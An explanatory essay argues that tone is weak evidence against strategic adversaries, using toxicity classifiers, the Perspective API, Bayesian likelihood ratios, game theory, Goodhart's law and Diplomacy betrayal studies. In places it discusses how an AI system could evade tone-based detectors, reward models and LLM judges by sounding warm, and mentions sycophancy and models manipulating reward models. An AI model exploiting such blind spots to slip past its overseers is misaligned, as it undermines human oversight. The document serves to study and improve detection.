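# Why tone is a weak signal for detecting strategic adversaries

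## What are valence cues, and which detectors rely on them?

A valence cue is a feature of wording that conveys positive or negative feeling, such as warmth, politeness, praise, anger or insult. Content moderators, AI companies and ordinary readers rely on these cues when they decide whether a message is harmful or whether an AI system is behaving well. The cues help as long as people who mean harm also sound hostile. They help much less against a strategic adversary, a person or AI system that pursues a harmful aim and chooses its visible behaviour to escape detection.

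*The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2024) reports that ToxicBert, a freely available program that scores text for abuse, flagged the sentence "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me ..." as toxic and threatening, though few human readers would expect violence. By contrast, the University of Washington's warning notice *"Are you available?" Gift Card Scam* quotes a message that contains no rude words and even offers repayment: "Can you go get some gift cards? I will reimburse later." It seems to come from the recipient's boss, but the sender is a thief who has checked the organisation chart and wants the numbers on the cards. The US Federal Trade Commission (2021) ignores tone in its advice on this fraud. It says that anyone who asks for payment by gift card is running a scam, and that the recipient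 should call the boss on a number that did not come from the email.

### How a text sounds, what it does and what its author intends

Psychologists call the pleasant–unpleasant dimension of meaning valence. The idea goes back to experiments published in 1957 by Charles Osgood and colleagues, in which people rated words on scales between opposites such as good–bad, heavy–light and strong–weak. According to Mohammad's *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), the good–bad dimension was the most prominent part of a word's connotation, ahead of strength and activity. Later work on emotion words found much the same three dimensions and called them valence, dominance and arousal. Thousands of English words now have human ratings on all three, and *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) uses these dimensions as axes for placing other psychological concepts.

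Sentiment analysis programs turn valence into a label (positive, negative or neutral) or a number. The result can mislead even as a measure of feeling. In Mohammad's example, a speaker remarks that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader who shows no feeling. Conversely, "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off" conveys frustration without an overtly negative word.

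Politeness overlaps with valence but is not the same thing. In *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) collected requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Five people rated each of more than 10,000 requests on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", and the researchers rescaled the ratings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Among the Wikipedia requests, those that expressed gratitude averaged 0.87, those with "could you" or "would you" 0.47, and those with an apology 0.36. Requests with "please" in mid-sentence averaged 0.49, but those with "please" at the start of a sentence averaged −0.30, presumably because it tends to introduce a blunt order there. Requests with cheerful words such as "wow" and "great" averaged only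 0.12. Much of politeness therefore seems to lie in acknowledging an imposition, which a phrase like "sorry to bother you" does without sounding happy.

These markers are regular enough for a program to detect. The researchers' classifier distinguished the most polite quarter of Wikipedia requests from the least polite quarter with 84% accuracy, compared with 87% for a new set of human raters. The markers are also easy to add to any request, including a scammer's request for gift cards.

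Toxicity is the most common label in automated moderation. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, quote an influential definition from 2018: "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition covers a message's manner and its likely effect on other people in the conversation, but not the sender's intent. The gift-card message is not toxic by this definition, so a program that gives it a low toxicity score is correct, but the low score does not show that the message is safe. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also acknowledges, when discussing its own rating instructions, that many kinds of harmful text fall outside typical definitions of toxicity.

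Some definitions do take intent into account. The French-language instructions in *ToxiFrench* (2025) make toxicity depend on the author's intent and the intensity of the remark, so a vulgar message or a light insult can count as non-toxic. The rules of Twitter, Meta and TikTok also refer to intent, as Wang and colleagues document. But labellers can only infer intent from the words and their context. Wang and colleagues reviewed 42 English-language datasets of online abuse and found that 20 mentioned intent to their labellers. Only 15 of the 42 provided any context, such as the preceding conversation or the poster's profile, so labellers for the other 27 had little except the wording to judge by.

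Unlike both camps, Berezin and colleagues define a message as toxic when its audience perceives a breach of norms and suffers stress as a result. Their examples are useful even to readers who reject that definition. A profane insult in Chinese has no effect on a recipient who cannot read Chinese, whatever its author intended, and a flirtatious joke can distress someone the speaker meant to compliment. Together with the first two messages, these examples show that the three properties can vary freely.

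| Message | How it sounds | What it does | What its author intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat over the dishes | Hostile | Complains about housework | To get help with the washing-up |
| Request for gift cards | Courteous | Asks for money under a false name | Theft |
| Insult in a language the recipient cannot read | Hostile, to those who can read it | Nothing | To offend |
| Unwelcome flirtatious joke | Friendly | Distresses the recipient | To please |

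The last two columns are the ones that matter for detecting adversaries. Tone is evidence about them only to the extent that adversaries and harmless people differ in tone. Statisticians express this difference as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a cue is from an adversary than from a harmless source.

### Four kinds of detector

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how rude, disrespectful or hateful a text is. Its developers gather comments, pay people to label them, and train a model to predict the labels. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse and censorship, says on its *Research* page that 5,000 crowd-workers rated about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for one public dataset. Commercial classifiers learn from far more data. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one that was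 trained on 38 million labelled records and gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Such tools were built to help moderators find abusive comments among many ordinary ones.

Developers use reward models to train AI systems, as a stand-in for human judgement, because no company can ask a person about every one of millions of answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. Developers then train a second model to produce answers that score well. The reward model therefore helps to decide which behaviour survives training, although catching adversaries was never its main purpose. If people prefer answers that please them, it may learn to give higher scores to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

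An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or classify the output of another model or a person. Building one can take no more than a page of instructions. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses one prompt that makes the model a toxicity judge and has it rate text from 1 (no toxic content whatsoever) to 5 (overtly and egregiously toxic). Another prompt includes a written policy and has the model answer only toxic or not toxic. LLM judges are attractive because they are fast and inexpensive, and can apply a new policy without new training. In principle the policy could cover fraud instead of rudeness, though the judge would still have to work from the text in front of it.

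Human raters are the oldest detectors, and they include professional moderators, crowd-workers and users who mark an answer as good or bad. The rating template in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) gave raters definitions of profanity, insults, threats and negative comments about identity, all of which a rater can look for in the wording of a single comment. Toxicity classifiers and reward models learn from such judgements, so they are likely to pick up any habit raters have of judging by tone.

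### Measuring a detector

How well a detector works depends on the adversary it faces. A naive adversary pursues a harmful aim without adapting to the detector, like a troll who insults strangers and does not care who notices. The gift-card thief is strategic, at least in adopting an ordinary office tone. Public forum comments include many trolls, so a good result on them is mainly evidence that a detector can catch naive adversaries.

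Researchers usually report a detector's results with a few standard metrics. Suppose a detector scores nine messages for hostility. The four harmful messages are two abusive threats, which score 0.9 and 0.8, and two courteous frauds, which score 0.3 and 0.2. The five harmless messages are the complaint about the dishes, which scores 0.7, and four others, which score 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. A moderator flags every message that scores above 0.6.

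- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the detector flags. Here it is 2 out of 4, or 50%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake. Here it is 1 out of 5, or 20%.
- AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nine messages form 20 such pairs, and the harmful message has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUC is 0.8.

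The threats account for most of the detector's AUC of 0.8. With the two frauds as the only harmful messages, the detector ranks 6 of 10 pairs correctly, and its AUC drops to 0.6.

*Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, checked Perspective API, the best-known toxicity classifier, against the majority vote of three of the paper's authors. It found a recall of 0.64, meaning that Perspective missed about a third of the texts the majority considered toxic. The test didn't measure how many frauds or other politely worded harms Perspective would find.

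### Perspective API and its closure

Much of the evidence about tone and automatic detection involves Perspective, which scores text for toxicity and grew out of research by Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had people label more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments for personal attacks, then trained a classifier that matched the pooled judgement of three crowd-workers on two measures, one of them AUC. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that Perspective appeared in February 2017 and that newspapers including *The New York Times* and *El País* adopted it. In August 2017 it gave "I am a man" a toxicity score of 0.20 and "I am a woman" 0.42, although neither sentence expresses any feeling. By 2022 Lees and colleagues had rebuilt the classifier to read text byte by byte, partly so that it could handle misspellings and emoji.

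Perspective, a tool for newspaper comment sections, was later also used to evaluate language models. Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington created RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of half-sentences designed to elicit offensive text from a language model. A tester has the model finish each sentence and sends the results to Perspective for scoring. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, described this as the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models and named Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among its users. Developers also ran Perspective over training data and removed what it flagged. A model could score well on the test by avoiding rude wording, whatever else it did.

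In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) survey 241 papers that use or study the tool. They warn that when the same classifier filters a model's training data and later grades the model, the grading can't reveal the classifier's mistakes because it repeats them. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues describe the scores as uncalibrated, which would undermine that reading. Scores also changed between versions of Perspective. When *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and around 200 changed the other way.

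Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool has fallen and Jigsaw's mission is moving to new challenges. The company offers no direct help with migration. Researchers will no longer be able to test the tool further or score new text on the scale that a decade of studies used. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure Perspective's biases, such as its tendency to over-flag African-American English, but cannot explain them, because Jigsaw has not documented who labelled the data or under what instructions. They have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the labelling guidelines. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, with record identifiers in place of the texts.

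Detectors will still judge text by its wording after Jigsaw's service ends. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Newer tools such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from a written prompt, so they aren't tied to Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. But as Hartmann and colleagues observe, whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition.

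## Why does a cue lose its value when the adversary can choose it?

Adversaries can weaken the evidence a detector draws from tone by copying the way harmless people write, regardless of where the detector gets its definition of harm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weaker that evidence becomes.

### The likelihood ratio

Let A mean that a source is an adversary, N that it is harmless, and H that it sounds hostile. P(A | H) stands for the probability of A given H. Bayes' rule gives one equation for adversaries and one for harmless sources:

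P(A | H) = P(H | A) × P(A) / P(H)

P(N | H) = P(H | N) × P(N) / P(H)

Dividing the first by the second removes P(H):

P(A | H) / P(N | H) = [P(A) / P(N)] × [P(H | A) / P(H | N)]

The left side is the odds that a hostile-sounding source is an adversary. On the right, the first bracket is the odds before considering tone, and the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 12 multiplies the odds by 12, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. An adversary can choose the numerator of this ratio, P(H | A), but has little influence over the denominator, P(H | N), which depends on how harmless people write.

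Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of sources are naive adversaries, and that 60% of these adversaries and 5% of harmless sources sound hostile. Out of 10,000 sources, 60 of the 100 adversaries and 495 of the 9,900 harmless sources sound hostile. The likelihood ratio for a hostile tone is 60/5, or 12. Most of the 555 hostile-sounding sources are harmless, but a hostile tone still raises the probability that a source is an adversary from 1% to about 11% (60/555).

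If 90 of the 100 adversaries copy the harmless tone, only 5% of those 90 sound hostile. On average, 4.5 of them and 6 of the ten naive adversaries sound hostile, for a total of 10.5. The table gives the results for this case and two others.

| What the adversaries do | Share of them that sounds hostile | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a hostile source is an adversary | Chance that a non-hostile source is an adversary |
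|---|---|---|---|---|
| None adapts | 60% | 12 | 10.8% | 0.42% |
| 90% copy the harmless tone | 10.5% | 2.1 | 2.1% | 0.94% |
| All copy it | 5% | 1 | 1.0% | 1.00% |
| All overshoot | 1% | 0.2 | 0.2% | 1.04% |

The ratio of 2.1 is an average across all one hundred adversaries. It is still 12 for the ten naive ones and 1 for the ninety who adapted, so the cue works well against a few adversaries and not at all against the rest. A developer who tested a detector on this mixture would find that hostility doubles the odds, and might wrongly conclude that the cue works a little against everyone.

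In the last row, adversaries sound hostile less often than harmless people, who sometimes lose their temper. Hostility is then evidence of innocence. Similarly, in the board game Diplomacy, unusual friendliness can precede a betrayal. A moderator who reviewed only the 496 hostile sources would find one adversary, whereas 496 sources picked at random would include about five. Suspecting courteous sources instead would hardly help, because 95% of harmless sources are courteous too, so the ratio for a non-hostile tone is only 99/95, or 1.04. Adversaries who heard about the reversed rule could also go back to sounding hostile 5% of the time, the same rate as harmless sources, and then no rule based on this cue alone would do better than chance.

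### Talk that costs nothing

Economists reached a similar result by asking when a listener should believe someone who has a motive to lie. They call a message "cheap talk" if it affects payoffs only through the listener's response. In an example from Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996), a company called Rayco must give Sally either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. If she would be bored in the undemanding job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding job with low ability, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe what she says about her ability.

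Farrell and Rabin then change one part of the example, making the demanding job pay better, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. A low-ability Sally now makes the same claim as a high-ability Sally, so the claim carries no information and Rayco is left with its 50–50 guess. On the example's payoffs, the undemanding job is then worth 1.5 to Rayco on average and the demanding one 0.5, so Sally gets the undemanding job even when she is able and says so truthfully. The possibility of lying without penalty hurts honest speakers as well as listeners.

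Between these extremes lies the model that Sobel and Crawford (1982) set out in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Their speaker wants the listener to believe something somewhat different from the truth, but not wildly different. In equilibrium, meaning a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker conveys only a range in which the truth lies. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the speaker can convey. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof and corrected it; the theorem stands.)

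The limit is easy to calculate in a special case from Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), part of a course at MIT. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the speaker wants the listener's guess to be too high by an amount b. Suppose the speaker can say only "low" or "high", with a cut-off at c. The listener guesses the middle of the range, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". A speaker whose number is exactly c must find these two guesses equally good, so the guess that speaker wants, c + b, must lie halfway between them. That gives c = 1/2 − 2b. With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the speaker can convey only which side of 0.3 the number lies on. Once b reaches 0.25, the "low" range disappears and the listener learns nothing from what the speaker says.

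An adversary facing a detector resembles Sally in the second example. It wants to pass as harmless whether or not it is, and harmless sources want the same. Wolitzky notes that when a speaker always prefers the same one of two responses, no equilibrium has informative messages. Speakers with fixed aims can still be informative about matters in which they have no stake. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller profits equally from selling either of two goods, and so can credibly tell a buyer which is better. A gift-card thief might also be truthful about which shop is nearest, but that does not help the victim.

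The listener in these models knows the speaker's motives and ignores uninformative talk, but real detectors and recipients may not. If they keep relying on courtesy after adversaries have learned to imitate it, they do worse than if they ignored tone.

### Signals that cost liars more

Some signals remain informative even when people can choose them. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how employers could use education to identify productive people even if it taught nothing useful. The explanation depends on education taking time, money and effort, and on less productive people needing more of these to get the same education. Spence calls the second condition a critical assumption.

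In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2. Employers pay a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and a wage of 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, which means y* is above 1. The more productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1, which means y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly.

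If education cost both groups y, it would not separate them, because both would meet the requirement when y* was below 1 and neither would when it was above 1. A costly signal therefore doesn't separate two groups unless it costs one of them more. A fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars can justify the effort of a long, gracious letter at least as easily as an honest person can.

Courtesy takes almost no effort for either a thief or a real boss. The phone check that the Federal Trade Commission recommends is much harder for the thief, which is the kind of difference Spence requires. The real boss only has to answer the phone, while the thief would have to take over the boss's line. Spence also distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from "indices", which they cannot. Age is an index because it changes, but not by anyone's choice. Tone is a signal, and an unusually easy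 one to alter.

### When the detector moves first

Machine-learning researchers have modeled the same problem as a game between a classifier and the people it classifies. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used this fact in admissions, parents would soon buy "an attic full of unread books".

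The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and may change some features, and each change has its own cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant gains from any change that costs less than 2 and turns a rejection into an acceptance. Jury wins when its decision is correct for Contestant's original features.

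Suppose a thief and an honest colleague send messages that are identical except for tone, and changing tone takes no effort. Both senders then need the same effort to produce any version that would satisfy Jury, so any rule Jury uses accepts both or rejects both. Hardt and colleagues derive a matching result for the case where each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit of change. Jury can then do as well as possible by weighting each feature by that amount, so a feature that takes no effort to change gets no weight.

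Features that are hard to change stay useful, though Jury has to allow for some gaming. To accept only people whose true score exceeds 5, measured in units of effort, it sets the bar at 7, because anyone above 5 can manage the effort needed to reach 7. Honest people who score between 5 and 7 must then raise their scores too.

Hardt and colleagues tried the approach on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places, half of which were labelled as spam. They based the cost of changing each feature on what a spammer would lose. Removing a web link or phone number would defeat the purpose of the message, so they gave that change a high cost. A spammer loses little by adding words, so they gave the word count a coefficient of 0.1. Their method outperformed a standard classifier even when they simulated only a small amount of gaming and gave the method the wrong costs. However,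 they calculated the spammers' responses from an assumed cost function rather than observing how real spammers responded to the new rule.

Hardt and colleagues' list of how hard each feature is to change includes the output of SentiStrength, a program that measures positive and negative feeling. They gave it a coefficient of 1, the same as the number of followers, which seems to contradict the argument about tone. They describe their values as "rather arbitrary", but this one may be reasonable for reviews, because a spammer who wants to damage a rival restaurant can't write a glowing review of it. The same change of tone wouldn't hinder an email that asks for gift cards. How hard a feature is to change depends on what the adversary is trying to do, so a detector's designer has to estimate it separately for each kind of harm.

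Later work questions the cost functions but not the basic point. In the functions behind the main result, moving between any two sets of features is free in one direction. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) says this "appears unrealistic" and uses a broader class of functions. The argument about the thief and the colleague assumes only that changing tone is free. Finding the best rule for general costs is much harder. Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating it closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proved a related hardness result for rules that are only locally optimal. But leaving out a feature that everyone can change for free doesn't require finding such a rule.

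### Goodhart's law with an opponent

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now apply Goodhart's law to many kinds of failure, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four groups. In regressional failures, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In extremal failures, extreme values of the measure may lie where the old relationship no longer holds. In causal failures, the person using the measure may break the relationship by intervening. In adversarial failures, someone else with different goals breaks it.

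Tone-based detection can suffer from all four variants of Goodhart's law, but the adversarial variant is the relevant one for strategic adversaries. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a version in which an agent learns which measure a regulator uses. That measure is the regulator's true goal plus some unrelated quantity X. The agent looks for cases where X is high and its own goal is also met, so that the regulator's selection advances the agent's goal. For a moderator who passes friendly messages, X would include greetings, thanks and apologies, which raise a friendliness score without making a message any safer. A fraudster who adds them is more likely to get through the filter, and may gain some credibility from having passed it.

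Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives separately, under the name "cobra effect". In the story behind the name, which may not be true, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. The breeders were responding to a reward tied to the wrong thing, not setting out to defeat the policy. An AI system might respond in the same way if its training rewarded warmth.

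A measure that becomes a target may become useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these outcomes the weak and strong forms of the law. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. A likelihood ratio of 1 resembles the weak form, and a ratio of 0.2 resembles the strong form if the moderator keeps treating hostility as a warning. The parallel is loose because their theorem concerns the effect of pushing a measure ever higher and does not require an opponent.

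Tone can also lose its value when nobody intends to deceive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The same could happen with warmth if careful writers tend to be both warm and accurate. The paper reserves the term "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates its reward model. The researchers thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, but expected that later models might, and warned that their results might then no longer hold.

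### When the argument fails

The argument holds only if an adversary can change its tone freely, without giving up its aim, and has a reason to do so. Each of these conditions is sometimes false.

Sometimes hostility is itself the harm. Someone who wants to humiliate a stranger with insults can't do it with compliments instead. In the terms of Hardt and colleagues, the cost of changing the feature is the whole value of the attack, as it is for a spammer who removes the link. A toxicity classifier that pushes such a person into politeness has prevented at least part of the damage. An extortionist, by contrast, needs the victim to understand the threat but does not need to be rude.

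Adversaries may also control their tone imperfectly, because people get angry, tire of pretending or dislike lying. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, cites experiments that point to an intrinsic aversion to lying. Kartik's model covers the cases between lying without penalty and being unable to lie. When the penalty grows with the size of the lie, some speakers reveal the truth about themselves, while others send the same exaggerated messages and can't be told apart. More speakers do the latter as the penalty falls towards zero, but a signal that is somewhat hard to fake still carries some information.

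An adversary's slips in tone are more useful to a detector that can observe more messages. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that every adversary tries to copy the harmless tone but sounds hostile in 8% of messages, compared with 5% for harmless senders. One hostile message then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and raises the probability of an adversary from 1% to 1.6%. If messages were independent, a detector would need about 570 messages from an adversary, on average, to multiply the odds by 100. It would need about four if the adversary sounded hostile in 60% of messages. A platform with years of someone's posts might collect enough evidence from such slips, but the recipient of a single email can't.

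The last exception is an adversary who does not know that the detector uses tone, and so has no reason to change it to avoid detection. Developers can try to preserve this ignorance by keeping their rules secret, but Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a fragile defence, because details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies the reverse case, in which the detector has to learn a good rule from repeated encounters, without information about its opponents' true features or how hard it is for them to change.

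Keeping a detector's use of tone secret helps less than keeping an obscure technical feature secret, because most people can guess that threats and insults attract attention. Many adversaries also need a person to trust them, which gives them a separate reason to be polite. A gift-card thief would write the same courteous message if no filter existed.

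## Do human deceivers sound hostile?

People who need someone's trust in order to deceive them usually sound friendly, and sometimes friendlier than honest people do. Some of the best evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Players rarely get far without allies, but a solo win is the most prestigious result, so attacking an ally often becomes worthwhile at some point. Players negotiate in private, then submit their orders simultaneously. There are no dice, so the outcome depends on what players can persuade each other to do.

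### Friendly messages before a betrayal

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) analysed 249 online games containing 145,000 messages. They inferred friendships from the players' orders. Using an army to support another player's move counted as an act of friendship, while invading a player's territory or supporting that player's enemy counted as hostile. Two players had a stable friendship if they had supported each other repeatedly over at least three seasons (the game's turns, which last about nine days each online). If a stable friendship ended in at least two hostile acts, the researchers counted it as a betrayal and the player who attacked first as the betrayer.

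Short alliances collapse more often than long ones, so the researchers paired each betrayal with an unbroken friendship of similar length at a similar stage of a game. They used only messages from before the last act of friendship, when both players were still acting as allies. In one such exchange, Germany proposed a joint campaign, and Austria replied "Sounds like a perfect plan!" and added thanks before invading Germany.

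Austria's reply was fairly typical. Eventual betrayers wrote a larger share of positive sentences than the matched players whose friendships lasted (p = 0.001, so a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times if there were no real difference). The researchers were somewhat surprised, and speculated that betrayers were overcompensating. Betrayers also used fewer words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims did (p = 0.03), but the study examined about sixteen features, and with that many tests one result at p = 0.03 could easily be luck.

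Niculae and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to recognise whether a season came from a friendship that would end in betrayal or one that would last. It was right 57% of the time, while always guessing "lasting" would have been right 52% of the time. If its errors fell evenly on the two groups, its warnings had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 (57/43), enough to raise the odds of betrayal by about a third. The only two features that counted towards betrayal were positive sentiment from the potential betrayer and more sentences per message. Negative sentiment counted against it, which is the kind of reversal that occurs when adversaries trying to sound harmless end up sounding friendlier than harmless people do.

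The victims apparently noticed nothing, since they kept supporting their attackers. But this is partly because of how the researchers built the dataset. A player who sensed treachery and attacked first would appear in it as the betrayer, so it contains no victims who expected the attack. The classifier's 57% shows that the messages contain some information about the betrayal, but it is weak evidence that a program reads people better than experienced players do.

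### Why change is more informative than level

The results for politeness differed from those for positive sentiment. Averaged over the whole friendship, betrayers were slightly more polite than their victims, but the difference was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09), and the classifier did not use politeness. The researchers then trained a second classifier, using only friendships that ended in betrayal, to pick out the last season before the final friendly act. Politeness did help this classifier. As the betrayal approached, betrayers became more positive but less polite, while their victims became more polite and made more requests.

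The two trends for betrayers are compatible, because a player can be enthusiastic about a shared plan while dropping phrases like "could you" and "sorry to bother you". Niculae and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. Betrayers who planned well in advance may have used politeness as cover. Alternatively, the victim's blunt requests may have made the alliance less attractive and hastened its end, in which case the betrayer was reacting to the victim's tone.

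In either case, the average over the friendship hides the change. Scoring each message separately would show that the player is polite and almost nothing else. Comparing a player's latest messages with their own earlier ones and with the partner's provides more evidence, but it requires a history of both people.

Even with that history, the second classifier was not very accurate. Only 14% of seasons came immediately before a betrayal, so the researchers measured success with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The classifier scored 0.31, while warning of betrayal every season would have scored about 0.25. Of the false alarms, 39% were near misses that came within two seasons of the last friendly act.

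### Lies that players labelled themselves

An attack reveals a betrayal but doesn't show which messages were lies. To find out, Peskov and colleagues (2020) had the players in twelve Diplomacy games mark whether each message they sent contained a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorts these lies into categories and finds that the most consequential kind, lies about the moves a player is about to make, accounts for less than 1.7% of all messages. Even a cue twice as common in such lies as in other messages would raise the probability that a message is such a lie from 1.7% to only 3.3%.

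Recipients rarely spot these lies. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), people played 24 games of Diplomacy against each other and Cicero, an AI system built for the game. They marked the lies they told and the messages they suspected. The human players told each other 45 deliberate lies, and the recipients identified five. Players were far more suspicious of Cicero and judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, although the researchers found more broken commitments among the human players.

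Some newer detectors rely less on how a message sounds. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied Avalon, a game in which two of five players secretly sabotage the group's missions. It gave a language model the conversation and the record of votes and failed missions, and trained the model to work out what each player wanted the others to believe. The best detector outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and matched Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model. Language models wrote most of the dialogue, so these results are weak evidence about how human liars talk. But in 20 games between people, the trained detectors still did better than the same model without this training.

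### What the meta-analyses found

Outside games, psychologists have spent decades looking for behaviour that gives liars away. The standard summary, a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues called *Cues to deception*, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues, from fidgeting to the amount of detail in a story. Many had little or no discernible link to lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming than truth-tellers, and their accounts were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections, such as spontaneous corrections.

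DePaulo and colleagues also found that liars were more tense and made a more negative impression, which seems to contradict the Diplomacy results. The settings may explain the difference. In a typical experiment, a student lies on instruction to a stranger, often face to face, and has no relationship to protect. A Diplomacy player has days to write a message and can delete a sour remark before sending it. Much of the negative impression may also come from the face and voice, which an email doesn't convey. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect a liar to seem less pleasant in an interview, but much less in writing.

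Psychologists usually express the strength of a cue as d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation within them. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d converts directly into the AUC of a detector that uses this cue alone:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Voice pitch, for example, differed by d = 0.59 between liars and truth-tellers in experiments where speakers were highly motivated to succeed, and hardly differed where they were not. A d of 0.59 gives an AUC of Φ(0.59/√2) = 0.66, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A randomly chosen liar would therefore have a higher voice than a randomly chosen truth-teller about two times in three.

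Human judges do slightly worse than that. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 292 samples of people judging whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. Average accuracy was about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. When judges rated deceptiveness on a scale instead of choosing between "lie" and "truth", their ratings of lies and truths differed by d = 0.40, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.61.

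People could fail to spot lies because they look for the wrong signs or because the right signs are faint. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations in four meta-analyses. Judges tended to call people liars if they seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59 across the studies), which would help a confident fraudster. But their judgements mostly followed cues that do have some connection with lying, so the main problem was that those cues are weak. This limits how much teaching people better cues can help.

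Researchers disagree about how weak the cues are. Some argue that laboratory studies understate them, because little is at stake in them and because the meta-analysis tested cues one at a time, whereas an investigator can combine several. The results for motivated speakers support this view. Luke's *Lessons From Pinocchio* instead uses simulations to show that small samples, few estimates per cue and the tendency to publish only positive results may have greatly inflated the published effects.

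With 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers, a difference has to reach about d = 0.64 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If journals publish only significant results, every published study of that size will report at least that difference, even if the true difference is 0.1. Estimates for motivated speakers are especially vulnerable to this inflation, because each rests on only part of an already small set of studies. High stakes may well make liars easier to spot, but we can't tell from these estimates by how much.

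Cues in the content of a statement seem to be more useful for detecting deception than nonverbal ones. According to Reality Monitoring theory, memories of real events contain more sights, sounds and context than invented accounts, which contain more traces of thinking. Programs can learn such patterns from labelled examples. Loconte and colleagues (2026) pooled 3,653 models that classify statements as true or deceptive and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, according to *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026).

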